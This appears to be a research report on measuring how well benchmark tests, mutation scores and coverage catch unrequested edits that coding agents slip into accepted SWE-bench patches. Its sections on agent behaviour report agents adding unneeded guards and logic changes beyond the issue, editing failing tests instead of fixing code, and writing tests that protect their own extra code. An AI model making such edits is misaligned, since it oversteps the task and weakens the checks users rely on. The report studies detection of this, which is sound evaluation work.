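| Condition not met | Unrequested edit | Why a test misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | A separate export function now rounds its totals | Neither test calls the export function |
| Infection | `size <= 0` becomes `size < 0` | Both tests use a size of 10, so both versions of the condition are false |
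| Propagation | `end = start + size` becomes `end = start + size + 1` | On page 3, `end` is 31 instead of 30, and the fix lowers either value to 25 |
| Revealability | `page_slice` also writes a line to the log | Neither test reads the log |

The pass-to-pass test does catch the third edit, because page 1 now ends at 11 instead of 10. An edit goes undetected only if no task test meets all four conditions. A crash is easier to detect than a wrong value, because an uncaught exception makes a test fail even if the test has no assertions.

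For a whole set of edits, the conditions multiply:

share detected = share run × share of those that alter the state × share of those that alter an output × share of those that a test checks

Suppose the tests run 60% of the edits. Half of those edits change the program's state, 80% of the ones that change the state also change an output, and a test checks that output in 75% of those cases. The tests then detect 18% of all the edits. Better inputs and stricter assertions could raise that figure, but not above 60%.

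### Coverage as a hard limit

If none of a task's tests run a particular line of existing code, editing that line doesn't change what the tests execute, so any test that passed before the edit will still pass unless it is flaky. Coverage therefore sets a hard limit on what the tests can detect, whereas a mutation score only estimates how much they detect.

There are a few exceptions in Python:

- **Loading a file.** Python compiles a whole file before running any of it. A syntax error inside a function that no test calls still breaks every test that imports the file. Importing also runs code outside functions, such as decorators and the expressions that set default arguments.
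- **Removing a name.** A test file may import a function without calling it. If the agent deletes or renames that function, the import fails.
- **Changing which function runs.** An agent may add a method to a subclass that replaces an inherited one. No existing line has changed, but tests that used the inherited method now run the new one.
- **Reading code as text.** Wang and colleagues found developers' tests that look for trailing whitespace in source files. Such a test can fail on an edit that never runs.

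Measuring coverage on the patched program handles some of these cases, because the new method and the code that runs on import appear in the coverage report. A deleted line cannot appear in that report, so the researcher has to check whether the tests ran it before the edit and whether anything still imports the deleted name. Coverage tools can also miss code that runs in a separate process, which would make the limit too low.

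### The graded files and the full test suite

Wang and colleagues do not report how much of each repository the pass-to-pass tests run. The closest figure from SWE-bench Verified, Li and colleagues' 40.8%, includes only the patch region.

Wang and colleagues measured what the benchmark misses by grading with only the test files that the developer's pull request changed. They took 877 accepted patches from three tools and ran every available test file in the repository, once with the agent's patch and once with the reference patch. They looked for tests that passed with the reference patch but failed with the agent's. To remove flaky tests, they reran those tests 20 times with the reference patch. They also ignored failures that concerned only coding conventions.

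| Tool | Accepted patches | Failed the full suite | Resolve rate before | Resolve rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 311 | 26 (8.4%) | 62.2% | 57.0% |
| LearnByInteract | 301 | 23 (7.6%) | 60.2% | 55.6% |
| OpenHands | 265 | 19 (7.2%) | 53.0% | 49.2% |

One of the failures came from a Django task about storing session data in an older format. CodeStory's patch passed the graded tests, but the data it encoded was incompatible with Django's existing function for decoding that format. A test in a file that the benchmark doesn't run caught the mismatch.

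The 7.8% is the share of accepted patches that fail, and some of these, like the Django one, failed because the fix was faulty. It therefore can't be read as a share of unrequested edits. It is also hard to interpret as evidence about distant code. Agents may rarely break such code, they may break it in ways that the rest of the suite doesn't check, or they may have run the existing tests themselves and repaired whatever failed.

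Even so, running every test file is an improvement that takes little human effort. Wang and colleagues recommend it as the default, excluding tests of coding conventions.

### Differences that the full suite also misses

To find out what the full suite misses, Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff, a tool that writes tests to tell an agent's patch from the reference patch. It works as follows:

1. It skips patches that are identical to the reference patch apart from comments.
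2. It runs the repository's tests and traces which functions lead to the code that either patch changed. It selects up to ten functions that the tests call directly, preferring those with the shortest route to the changed code.
3. It shows a language model, GPT-4o-mini, both patches and the relevant code, and asks for tests of each selected function that pass with one patch and fail with the other.
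4. It gives the model two chances to repair tests that fail with both patches.
5. It runs each remaining test 20 times with each patch. It keeps the test if all 20 runs pass with one patch and at least one run fails with the other.

The last rule is rather lenient. A flaky test that fails at random once in 20 runs, whichever patch is in place, would satisfy it 46% of the time. Few such tests should reach the repeated runs, though, because a test must first show a difference between the patches.

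PatchDiff found a difference for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%). Of those 260, 215 (82.7%) had passed the full suite. On the 133 patches where the tools could be compared, PatchDiff found differences for 56, while two existing test generators, Pynguin and CoverUp, found none.

A patch that differs from the reference patch isn't necessarily wrong. Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the 260 patches by hand and judged 22 to be wrong and 4 to be correct. They could not decide on the other 51, mostly because the issue didn't specify the behaviour in question.

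They also traced the cause of each difference. In 36 cases, both patches made the same change but implemented it differently. In 21 cases (27.3%), the agent had changed behaviour that the developer left alone. Thirteen of those changes handled extra situations, such as a special input, and eight altered the program's ordinary logic. If the sample is representative, about 8% of accepted patches contain an extra change that PatchDiff could expose.

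That 8% is the part of the study closest to unrequested edits. In one example from Django, LearnByInteract fixed the bug but also repeated a line that adds an item to a list, so the list contained duplicates. The patch passed the graded tests.

PatchDiff needs a developer's test that leads to the changed code, so it can't find differences in code that no test reaches. The 215 patches that passed the full suite therefore mostly went undetected for other reasons. In a task from the algebra library SymPy, creating a point with evaluation turned off raised an error about imaginary coordinates, even when the coordinates were real. CodeStory's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. The developers' tests ran the new code, but none combined an imaginary coordinate with evaluation turned off, so the infection condition failed.

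The three tools resolved between 53% and 62% of tasks, well below current models, so the rates may be different now.

### Bugs planted across whole repositories

*SWE-smith* provides evidence from code far outside the patch region. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) planted bugs in working repositories to create large numbers of training tasks for coding agents. For each of 128 Python repositories, they generated changes throughout the code, ran the test suite on each change and kept those that broke at least one passing test. The yield is the share of changes they kept.

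| How the bug was made | Candidates | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| A language model adds a bug to a function or class | 31,950 | 56.0% |
| A language model rewrites a function from its header and description | 11,908 | 35.0% |
| A language model undoes an old pull request | 6,934 | 33.8% |
| A program alters the code by a fixed rule | 38,866 | 40.2% |
| Several bugs that each broke a test, combined | 10,416 | 96.9% |
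| All methods | 100,074 | 50.1% |

(The text of *SWE-smith* gives 13.18% for undoing pull requests, but the counts of 2,344 successes from 6,934 candidates give 33.8%.)

A yield is calculated much like a kill rate, but the 96.9% yield for combined bugs has little meaning as a kill rate because Yang and colleagues combined only bugs that had already broken a test. Without the combined bugs, the overall yield is 44.7%.

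Several choices affect how far that 44.7% applies to a benchmark task:

- SWE-smith runs a repository's test suite, while SWE-bench runs a few files from it. The pass-to-pass tests of a typical task would catch fewer of the same bugs.
- The repositories come from the 5,000 most downloaded Python packages. Each has at least 1,000 stars on GitHub and passes more than 80% of its existing tests. Less popular projects may have weaker tests. The selection also leaves out all 12 SWE-bench repositories.
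- One of the prompts asks the model for a bug that will break existing tests, which should raise the yield.
- Yang and colleagues discard any bug that makes the tests run for more than two minutes. A mutation study might count such a timeout as a kill.
- A candidate that doesn't break a test may be harmless. A model that rewrites a function from its description may simply write it correctly.

The yield was below 25% in 10 repositories and above 75% in 27. Yang and colleagues observed that it was generally lower where the tests covered less code.

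Four of the fixed rules alter expressions much as ordinary mutation operators do, such as by changing an operator or adding 1 to a number. They broke a test in 1,415 of 5,118 attempts (27.6%). In Goel and colleagues' experiment on changed lines, the task tests killed 77.1% of mutants. Part of that gap comes from the different repositories and rules. For example, one SWE-smith rule swaps the two sides of an operator, which has no effect when adding two numbers. The gap is also consistent with tests checking the code around a recent fix more closely than the rest of the repository.

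A small check in *SWE-smith* gives similar evidence. Yang and colleagues took 100 Django tasks from SWE-bench and tried to undo the developers' fixes in a recent version of Django. They recreated 92 of the tasks, with tests that failed as a result, compared with 33.8% for pull requests in general. SWE-bench includes a fix only if a test fails without it, so its tasks come from the parts of a repository where developers had just written tests. If an agent breaks code elsewhere, there may be no test that fails.

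### Methods that tests run but do not check

Some functions have tests that run them but would still pass if the functions did nothing. Niedermayr, Juergens and Wagner (2016) called these pseudo-tested methods in *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?*

Niedermayr and colleagues looked for pseudo-tested methods using whole-body mutation, which replaces everything inside a method. They deleted the body of each method that returns nothing. For each method that returns a number or text, they made two mutants that always return a fixed value, such as 0 in one and 1 in the other. A method is pseudo-tested if at least one test runs it but no test fails on any of its mutants.

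Their example is a small calculator that starts at zero. A test adds 6 and checks that the total is even. If the body of the `add` method is missing, the total stays at zero, which is also even, so the test passes. The test runs every line of the calculator but doesn't show that it can add.

Niedermayr and colleagues studied 14 Java projects and found that the average share of pseudo-tested methods was 11.4% for unit tests and 35.5% for system tests. They also multiplied method coverage by the share of covered methods that the tests check at all. The table gives the result for four of the projects.

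| Project | Type of test | Methods run | Of those, pseudo-tested | Methods run and checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apache Commons Lang | unit | 93.0% | 1.9% | 91.3% |
| Histone | system | 73.0% | 24.8% | 54.9% |
| Struts 2 | system | 27.0% | 45.9% | 14.6% |
| LittleProxy | system | 45.4% | 71.4% | 13.0% |

They treated the last column as an upper bound on how much of the code the tests can protect. This bound is less reliable than the one coverage gives because, as Niedermayr and colleagues acknowledge, a faulty edit to a pseudo-tested method can still make a test fail by crashing the program.

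In the later study by Vera-Pérez and colleagues, the share of pseudo-tested methods was 9% overall and ranged from 1% to 46% in individual projects. The highest share was in a library for scientific images, where 62 of the 72 pseudo-tested methods belonged to one class that adds descriptive data to medical scans. The tests ran all that code but never checked the data.

In the same study, full test suites ran between 1% and 89% of a project's methods, with a median of 64%. So even a benchmark that graded with every available test could not detect ordinary edits to many functions. Projects with lower coverage also tended to have more pseudo-tested methods among those their tests ran.

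Developers who reviewed 101 of the pseudo-tested methods thought only 30 were worth testing better. It is reasonable for developers not to spend time on the other 71, but if a coding agent made unrequested edits to those methods, most of the edits would pass a benchmark's tests.

Pseudo-tested code may be especially common far from a patch. Pass-to-pass tests come from files that test one part of the repository, and they run code elsewhere mostly because that part depends on it. This makes them similar to system tests, which run a lot of code and check only the end result. The Java studies do not show how large the effect would be on SWE-bench, where the tests and the language are different.

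At least one agent benchmark, *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), already uses whole-body mutation. In 90 of its tasks, an agent must write tests that pass on the working code and fail after the benchmark replaces the relevant code with a stub that does nothing. This rules out tests that check nothing, but a test can meet the requirement by checking only one of a function's effects. Another 70 tasks ask the agent to reorganise code without changing its behaviour, and for these the benchmark runs the project's test suite before and after the agent's patch.

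### Mutating code at increasing distance from the patch

The evidence so far comes from different repositories, tests and kinds of change, so it can't show how quickly detection falls as edits move away from the patch. An experiment on SWE-bench Verified could measure this directly:

1. Apply the reference patch and run the task tests with a coverage tool that records which lines each test runs.
2. Sort the repository's functions into five bands: functions that the patch changes, functions that directly call them or that they call, other functions in the same files, functions in other files of the same package, and everything else.
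3. Draw the same number of mutants at random from each band.
4. If no test ran the mutated line, check that the program still loads and count the mutant as a survivor. Otherwise, run the task tests and record every test's result.
5. Run the full test suite on the survivors.

For each band, the researcher would report the share of mutants the tests run and the share of those they kill, with separate results for the pass-to-pass tests. The full-suite runs would show how many of the surviving mutants the developers' other tests could have caught. The remedy for a low score depends on this count, because a benchmark can easily run more of the existing tests, but someone has to write any that are missing.

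The experiment would need a manageable amount of computing time. Two mutants per band from each of 200 tasks would make 2,000 mutants. At one minute per run, the task tests would take at most 33 hours on one machine, and less if many mutants are on lines that no test runs. The full-suite runs would take longer, but the researcher could restrict them to a sample of surviving mutants. If half the mutants in a band die, and outcomes within a task are about as correlated as in Goel and colleagues' data, the margin of error for that band would be about 5.8 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a fall in the kill rate from 77% near the patch to 50% further away.

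Neither Goel and colleagues nor Li and colleagues ran such an experiment, although someone else may have. One could get a first estimate for two bands, without running more tests, by comparing the kill rates of Goel and colleagues' existing mutants inside and outside the functions that the developer changed. This estimate would leave out code that no agent in the study had edited.

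## Whether mutants resemble the edits agents make unasked

Mutants resemble some of the edits that agents make unasked, mainly small changes to existing code. They do not resemble added code, such as a new guard or option, which agents seem to write often. Studies of real faults partly support using mutants as stand-ins for other changes. But agents can run the existing tests and fix failures before submitting a patch, so the edits that remain are probably harder to catch than mutants.

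### Five kinds of unrequested edit

How likely a test is to detect an edit depends first on what kind of edit it is.

| Kind of edit | Example | Can a task test detect it? | Operators that imitate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes what existing code does | `size <= 0` becomes `size < 0` | Yes, with the right input and check | Most of them |
| Adds behaviour | A type check or a new optional argument | Only if an input triggers the addition | None directly |
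| Leaves behaviour alone | A renamed variable, a comment, documentation | Almost never | None on purpose, though equivalent mutants have the same effect |
| Changes configuration | A higher minimum version for a dependency | Rarely | None, because the tools mutate Python code |
| Changes test files | A new test of the fix | Almost never | None |

Changed behaviour is not always easy to distinguish from added behaviour. The type check in the date parser adds a branch, but it also changes the result for a number from a `TypeError` to `None`. A new option is more clearly an addition. Suppose an agent gives `page_slice` an argument `clamp=True`, which callers can set to `False` to turn off the developer's fix. No existing test uses the new argument, so the tests can catch a mistake in the default behaviour but not in the behaviour when `clamp=False`.

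Some mutation operators come close to imitating a guard. Forcing a condition to be true can make a function return `None` early, as the type check does. But the mutant usually also returns `None` for ordinary inputs, which the type check does not affect, so almost any test of the function kills the mutant.

Goel and colleagues measured how common most of these kinds are in accepted patches. They sorted each changed block by its file path and content. A block in a Python file counted as comments or formatting if removing it left the parsed program unchanged, ignoring docstrings, so a renamed variable counted as code. They defined "extra edits" as all test edits plus every other block that the task tests did not need. On SWE-bench Verified, 61% of these were in test files, 21% were code, 13% were documentation and 5% were comments or formatting. These shares add up to 100%, so configuration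 edits must be rare. On DeepSWE, whose tasks are larger features, code made up 58% of extra edits.

On SWE-bench Verified, about 79% of the extra edits are of kinds the task tests can hardly detect. Many reviewers would welcome the new tests among them. A detection rate over all the extra edits would mostly reflect how many tests and documentation changes an agent writes, so it makes more sense to calculate the rate only for code edits that change behaviour.

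Grading leaves some test files as the agent wrote them, and these files contained 2,023 (17%) of the 11,640 blocks of test changes. Only 26 of the 11,640 blocks affected the task tests' result. Mutation tools don't cover edits to tests, since the usual practice, as *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?* (2021) describes, is to change the program and leave its tests alone.

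### What the probes found in real patches

Goel and colleagues' behavioural probes are the best evidence on what unneeded code does. The method, modelled on PatchDiff, starts with a code unit whose removal left the task tests passing:

1. A language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, reads the issue and the change that removing the unit would make. It does not see the task tests or the developer's patch.
2. It writes eight probes, which call the changed code and print labelled outputs.
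3. The researchers run the probes on three versions of the program: one with the agent's full patch, one with that patch minus the unit, and one with the developer's patch.
4. If the outputs differ with and without the unit, the researchers check which of the two the developer's version matches.

For the date parser's type check, a probe might call `parse_date(5)`. The agent's version returns `None`, but the version without the check and the developer's version both raise a `TypeError`. The type check would therefore count as an unrequested change in behaviour.

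| Result | Code units | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's version behaves like the patch without the unit | 1,586 | 44.6% |
| Developer's version behaves like the full patch | 1,263 | 35.5% |
| Developer's version matches neither | 169 | 4.7% |
| Probes disagree | 133 | 3.7% |
| No difference on any probe | 408 | 11.5% |
| All probed units | 3,559 | 100% |

The 35.5% are units that do something the developer's fix also does but the task tests don't check, so calling them unrequested would be wrong. The 169 units that match neither version are ambiguous, because an agent could have added something nobody wanted or implemented a vague request differently from the developer.

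Claude Opus 5.5 also probed 388 of the units. The two models gave the same answer on whether a unit changed behaviour for about 88% of these, but chance alone would give about 74%, because both models found a change in most units. The resulting kappa is 0.53, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The models agreed much better on how to classify the changes, choosing the same class for 287 of 308 units (93%).

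No person has checked the classifications. Goel and colleagues prepared 80 code units for people to label, but so far only language models have labelled them. Another experiment gives the classifications some indirect support. The researchers showed models finished patches, usually their own, and asked them to justify or drop each block. The models defended most of the units that the probes had classed as unrequested changes, but they dropped 40.5% of them, compared with 14.7% of the units that matched the developer's behaviour.

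### Where unrequested edits fall

Of 14,591 code units in the agents' patches, 2,607 (18%) lie outside every function that the developer touched. Some of these units are legitimate, since an agent may fix a bug in a different place than the developer did. Passing the task tests required 38% of the 2,607 units, compared with about 82% of the units inside the functions the developer touched.

Of the unneeded units, 43% are outside the functions in the reference patch, so a mutation study restricted to those functions leaves them out. Goel and colleagues do not report how far away these units are, and many may be in adjacent functions.

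Even inside the right functions, mutants may not be on the right lines. A tool can mutate any line where an operator applies, so a function full of arithmetic gets many mutants. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018), a study of methods for deciding which tests to run first, raised a similar concern that real faults may be less evenly spread through a program than mutants are.

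Agents mostly write unneeded code on purpose. Goel and colleagues traced each unit of it to the step where the agent wrote it. 83% came from steps in which the agent was writing its fix, and only 4% from steps such as debugging. They give raising or swallowing an exception on nearby inputs as a typical effect. This fits Wang and colleagues' smaller sample, in which most of the extra changes handled additional situations.

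A guard that an agent adds deliberately is normally meant to keep ordinary inputs working. A mutation tool changes code without regard to whether it still works, and many of its changes break a function for nearly every input. If most unrequested edits are careful additions like these guards, tests will catch a smaller share of them than of mutants.

### Why these counts give no detection rate

All of these counts come from accepted patches, so they leave out every unrequested edit that a task test caught. There could be many such edits, since the models' resolve rates suggest that the benchmark rejected about 1,800 attempts. Many of those patches probably had a faulty fix, but in others an unrequested edit may have broken a test.

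The accepted patches contain about 1,900 code units that change behaviour without matching the developer's version. If one in ten of the rejected attempts contained one unrequested edit that a test caught, the tests would have caught 180 edits and missed about 1,900, a detection rate of 9%. If every rejected attempt contained one such edit, the rate would be 49%. Both figures ignore any edits that the tests missed in the rejected patches, and nothing in the published data favours one over the other.

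A researcher could narrow this range by removing code units from rejected patches one at a time and checking whether any failing tests start to pass. Goel and colleagues leave the study of unsuccessful attempts to future work.

### Evidence that mutants can stand in for real faults

No published study seems to have compared mutants directly with unrequested edits. The closest evidence concerns real faults, which are mistakes that developers made and later fixed.

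Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005) found that mutants were similar to real faults. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) later summarized their result as no practically significant difference between the share of mutants killed and the share of real faults detected. Setting a ceiling on detection requires this kind of comparison, because it shows whether the two rates are at the same level. But all 38 real faults came from one C program of about 6,000 lines. When Namin and Kakarla later used a different mutation tool on the same program, they found only a weak correlation. Andrews and colleagues also found that faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones, which is a reason to be cautious about changes that someone makes deliberately.

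Just and colleagues ran a much larger study, with 357 real faults from five Java programs and 230,000 mutants. They tested the coupling effect, the idea that tests that catch simple faults also catch complex ones:

1. They took a fault that developers had fixed and removed any unrelated changes from the fix.
2. They built two sets of the developers' tests that differed by a single test, the one that exposes the fault.
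3. They mutated the fixed program, using only the classes that the fix had changed.
4. They counted the fault as coupled to mutants if the extra test killed at least one mutant that the other tests had missed.

By this measure, 73% of the faults were coupled to at least one mutant. Part of the effect came from coverage. When the extra test ran new lines of code, the mutation score rose in 94% of cases and the test killed 28 more mutants on average, compared with 59% of cases and two more mutants when it ran no new lines.

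Just and colleagues also generated 35,141 test sets automatically. For 194 faults, they could compare sets that caught the fault with sets that missed it, counting only mutants in code that both sets ran. The sets that caught the fault had significantly higher mutation scores for 182 of the 194 faults. So running more code doesn't fully explain the relationship between killing mutants and catching faults.

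### Faults that no mutant matches

The other 95 faults (27%) were not coupled to any mutant. Better mutation operators could help with 32 of them, for example by swapping two arguments of a function call. For the remaining 63, Just and colleagues saw no obvious operator that would work. In 37 of these, the fix rewrote or modified a wrong algorithm.

Seven of the 63 faults were extra code that the developer later deleted, so they most closely match an agent's unrequested guard. For instance, one faulty function in the Closure compiler had an extra branch that returned early for certain assignments. Operators that alter or delete existing code can't recreate this branch because the fixed program doesn't contain it.

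A mutant can be coupled to a fault without resembling it, because the same test may catch both. The date parser shows that this coupling can also fail. Suppose a developer adds a test that calls `parse_date(5)` and expects a `TypeError`, which would catch the agent's type check. The new test kills two of the four mutants of the developer's fix, the one that changes `==` to `!=` and the one that forces the condition to be true. The tests of the empty string and a real date already kill both, so the mutation score stays at 75%, even though the tests can now catch an edit they used to miss.

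*Mutations: How Close are they to Real Faults?* (Gopinath, Jensen and Groce, 2014) raises another objection, that a typical fault involves more than the smallest possible change to the code and seldom matches a traditional mutation operator. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) similarly says that standard operators may produce too many simple arithmetic and logic errors and too few errors in algorithms or data structures.

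Whether tests catch an edit depends less on its size than on how many inputs it affects and whether the tests use any of those inputs. A ten-line guard for an unusual input, for example, can be much harder to catch than a ten-line rewrite of the main calculation.

### How much of the correlation comes from the number of tests

Just and colleagues controlled for coverage but not for the number of tests. *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (Papadakis, Shin and colleagues, 2018) argued that test count could explain much of the correlation. Adding tests usually kills more mutants and catches more faults, so the two rates rise together.

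They analysed 231 of the Java faults from the same collection and 68 faults from four C programs. For each fault, they drew 10,000 random sets of tests from a large pool of developer-written and generated tests, then compared each set's mutation score with whether the set caught the fault. When the sets varied in size, most correlations were between 0.35 and 0.75. When the sets were the same size, the correlations fell to roughly 0.05 to 0.20.

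High mutation scores were still useful. Papadakis and colleagues compared the top-scoring 10% of test sets with randomly chosen sets of the same size. Where the difference was statistically significant, the high-scoring sets were on average 11 percentage points more likely to catch a Java fault and 46 points more likely to catch a C fault. They showed no significant improvement for 40% of the Java faults and 13% of the C faults.

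To find out why the correlation was so weak, they measured how closely each mutant behaved like the real fault:

similarity = tests that catch both ÷ √(tests that kill the mutant × tests that catch the fault)

If four tests kill the mutant, nine catch the fault and three do both, the similarity is 3 ÷ √36, or 0.5. Half of the faults had at least one mutant with a similarity of 0.9 or more, but only about 1% of all mutants scored above 0.5. A few mutants closely resemble a given fault, and the mutation score combines them with many unrelated ones.

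*How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults* compared 32,002 mutants with 144 real faults and found that 9.92% of the mutants were strongly coupled to them. It used a different scale, based on how many tests failed and why, so the 9.92% and the 1% aren't directly comparable. Both figures suggest that most mutants don't closely resemble any particular fault.

### What carries over from faults to unrequested edits

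The mechanism carries over completely, because a test responds to what a program does, whatever the reason for the change.

The numbers apply less well to unrequested edits. Just and colleagues looked for faults with an unquestionably undesirable effect and kept only those that one of the developers' tests exposed. An unrequested edit may be harmless, and there may be no test that exposes it. The 73% coupling rate therefore applies to a more detectable kind of change, and the rate for unrequested edits could well be lower.

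The weak correlation in Papadakis and colleagues' study is also less damaging than it sounds. They tried to predict whether a set of tests would catch one particular fault, which is hard to predict from an average over many mutants. A claim about a benchmark covers thousands of edits across hundreds of tasks, so some of the randomness would cancel out.

But even a strong correlation between mutation scores and the share of unrequested edits that tests catch would not show that the score is an upper limit on that share. Suppose three benchmarks have mutation scores of 60%, 70% and 80%. If their tests catch 30%, 35% and 40% of unrequested edits, the correlation is perfect and each score is twice the share caught. If the tests instead catch 70%, 80% and 90%, the correlation is still perfect, but each score is lower than the share caught.

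The detection rate also depends on the agent. In Goel and colleagues' study, Gemini 3.7 Flash left 1.23 unneeded code units per task and Claude Sonnet 5 left 0.34, although their resolve rates were nearly the same. If the amount varies that much, the mix of edits probably varies too. A mutation score computed on the reference-patched program is the same for every agent, so it can't reflect these differences.

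### Edits that have already passed the agent's tests

An agent can run most of the pass-to-pass tests while it works, so the edits in a submitted patch, unlike mutants, may already have been screened using those tests.

Real faults go through a similar filter. In Just and colleagues' study, each faulty program passed every test in the set that lacked the fault-exposing test. Papadakis and colleagues suggest that such selection may help explain why mutants differ from real faults, since real faults "escape programmer's attention".

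To illustrate how much the filter could matter, suppose an agent makes 100 unrequested edits. The pass-to-pass tests would catch 50 of them, and the fail-to-pass tests would catch another 10. The agent runs the pass-to-pass tests and removes some of the edits they catch.

| Share of failing edits the agent removes | Edits submitted | Edits the task tests catch | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
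| None | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Half | 75 | 35 | 47% |
| 90% | 55 | 15 | 27% |
| All | 50 | 10 | 20% |

If a researcher planted the same 100 changes as mutants, the tests would kill 60% of them however careful the agent was. In general, if the pass-to-pass tests catch a share *p* of the original edits, the fail-to-pass tests catch a further share *f*, and the agent removes a share *r* of the edits that fail pass-to-pass tests, then

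detection rate = (*p*(1 − *r*) + *f*) ÷ (1 − *pr*)

This rate can never exceed *p* + *f*, the rate without the filter, because removing edits that the tests would have caught leaves a set that is at least as hard to catch.

Goel and colleagues' kill rates of 45.6% for the older tests and 77.1% for the task tests give a rough idea of how large the effect could be on SWE-bench Verified. If agents' edits were just like those mutants, and agents used the older tests to remove every edit that failed, the task tests might catch as few as 58% of the remaining edits.

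It is unclear how thoroughly agents filter their edits in practice. In 4,860 of 6,728 accepted patches (72%), the agent reached a point where all of its own tests passed, but those runs may not have included every pass-to-pass test. Most of the filtering seems to happen before that point, since the patches already passed the task tests in 97.3% of the cases that the researchers graded, and later edits rarely changed the code. A final patch doesn't show what the agent removed earlier, but Goel and colleagues can reconstruct the patch after each editing step. A researcher could run the pass-to-pass tests on those intermediate versions and count the edits that broke a test and that the agent later removed.

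The filter can also fail when an agent responds to a failing test by changing the test instead of the code. Grading usually restores the original test, which then catches the edit to the code.

An agent's own tests may help it find accidental damage, but they are a poor filter for deliberate additions. An agent that adds the type check may also add a test that requires `parse_date(5)` to return `None`. Among patches that edited tests and contained unneeded code, 37.8% of the test changes referred to names that appeared only in the unneeded code. In a simulation that removed unneeded units whenever the agent's tests still passed, those tests prevented the removal of 617 of 2,717 units (23%).

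## When a mutation score is an upper bound on detection

A mutation score is an upper bound on the share of unrequested edits that tests catch, but only if the mutants fall in the same places as those edits and are at least as easy to catch. The mutants behind the published scores for SWE-bench Verified probably don't meet these conditions, so the tests could catch a larger share of unrequested edits than of mutants, or a far smaller one. Coverage gives a firmer limit, because tests cannot catch an edit that has no effect on anything they run.

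### Both rates as weighted averages

Start by dividing all edits into classes that don't overlap, such as "constants changed in a function that the fix touched" or "documentation". Four numbers describe each class *i*:

- *aᵢ* is the share of agents' unrequested edits that belong to the class;
- *dᵢ* is the chance that such an edit makes at least one task test fail;
- *mᵢ* is the share of mutants that belong to the class;
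- *kᵢ* is the share of those mutants that the task tests kill.

The detection rate *D* and the mutation score *M* are then sums over all the classes:

*D* = Σ *aᵢdᵢ*

*M* = Σ *mᵢkᵢ*

Subtracting one from the other gives

*M* − *D* = Σ *mᵢ*(*kᵢ* − *dᵢ*) + Σ (*mᵢ* − *aᵢ*)*dᵢ*

The sum with *kᵢ* − *dᵢ* measures how much easier mutants are to catch than edits of the same class. The sum with *mᵢ* − *aᵢ* measures the effect of mutants and edits having different mixes of classes, and it is zero if the shares match. If they do match and *kᵢ* is at least as large as *dᵢ* in every class, *M* is an upper bound on *D*.

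In practice, a researcher who wants to use *M* as an upper bound needs:

- the same shares of mutants and unrequested edits in each class;
- mutants that are at least as easy to catch as the edits in every class;
- a score that leaves out equivalent mutants, since they lower *kᵢ* and can push it below *dᵢ*;
- an upper confidence limit instead of the measured score, if the mutants are only a sample.

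*M* may still exceed *D* when a condition fails, but it isn't guaranteed to. Some classes also have no mutants. Mutation tools don't edit documentation, for example, so the shares can't match for an agent that edits it.

### How each condition can fail

The share of mutants in each part of the code should match the share of the agent's edits there, even if mutants and edits are equally easy to catch. If tests catch 90% of changes inside the functions that the fix touches and 20% of changes elsewhere, a researcher who takes half the mutants from each region gets a score of 55%. An agent that makes 80% of its unrequested edits inside those functions will have 76% of them caught, so the score is not an upper bound. If the agent instead makes 80% of them elsewhere, the tests catch only 34%, and the score is a valid but loose upper bound.

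The condition about ease of detection fails if agents make cruder changes than the mutation tool does. Suppose dozens of modules import a small helper function, and an agent deletes it because it thinks nothing uses it. Nearly every task test then fails on import. A mutation tool would only alter the helper slightly, perhaps by changing a default value, and the tests might miss half of those mutants. If all unrequested edits were deletions like this one, *D* would be close to 100% and *M* would be 50%. An agent that runs the tests would usually notice the failure and restore the function, but not every agent will.

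Measurements in *Descartes* (Vera-Pérez, Monperrus and Baudry, 2018) support this example. The paper compares two Java mutation tools on 21 projects. Descartes replaces whole method bodies, while Gregor makes small changes such as negating a condition. The comparison covers only mutants that the tests ran, in methods that both tools mutated.

| Project | Whole-method mutants killed | Small mutants killed | Gap |
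|---|---|---|---|
| JOpt Simple (smallest gap) | 95.5% | 93.6% | 1.8 points |
| Google Gson (median gap) | 93.9% | 82.2% | 11.7 points |
| SCIFIO (largest gap) | 93.8% | 48.4% | 45.4 points |

In all 21 projects, the tests killed a larger share of the whole-method mutants than of the mutants with smaller changes. Equivalent mutants may explain part of the gap, since small changes are more likely to leave behaviour unchanged. But other code can still call an emptied method, so deleting the method should be even easier to catch.

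In a separate study of the same 21 projects, Vera-Pérez and colleagues found that every project had pseudo-tested methods, which the tests execute but whose entire bodies can be removed without any test failing. The rank correlation between the two tools' scores across the projects was only 0.6, so a researcher could not reliably convert one score into the other.

The relationship between mutation scores and real faults also changes with the score. According to *Selecting Fault Revealing Mutants* (2018), earlier research found that tests become significantly better at revealing faults only once their mutation score is high. A ratio of *D* to *M* measured on a well-tested benchmark might therefore be wrong for a poorly tested one.

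Choosing harder mutants makes this condition more likely to fail. If a model wrote the mutants to pass the tests, as in the work of Li and colleagues, the mutation score could easily be lower than the share of ordinary edits that the tests catch, in which case it would not be an upper bound on that share. Mutants that are too easy only make the bound loose.

Equivalent mutants can also stop the score from being an upper bound. The `page_slice` example has one, which lowers its score from 80% to 67%, so the tests could catch more than 67% of the edits that change behaviour.

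Sampling can break it too. Even if a score meets every other condition, a random sample of mutants gives a score below the true one about half the time. Gopinath, Alipour and colleagues, in *How Hard Does Mutation Analysis Have to Be, Anyway?*, derived a cautious rule for the number of mutants, *n*:

*n* ≥ 1 ÷ (4*ε*²*δ*)

Here *ε* is the largest error the researcher will accept, and *δ* is the chance of exceeding it. With 1,000 mutants and a 5% chance of a larger error, *ε* is about 7 percentage points, so a measured score of 77% would support an upper bound of 84%. In experiments on 158 Java projects, the error with 1,000 mutants was as low as 2 points.

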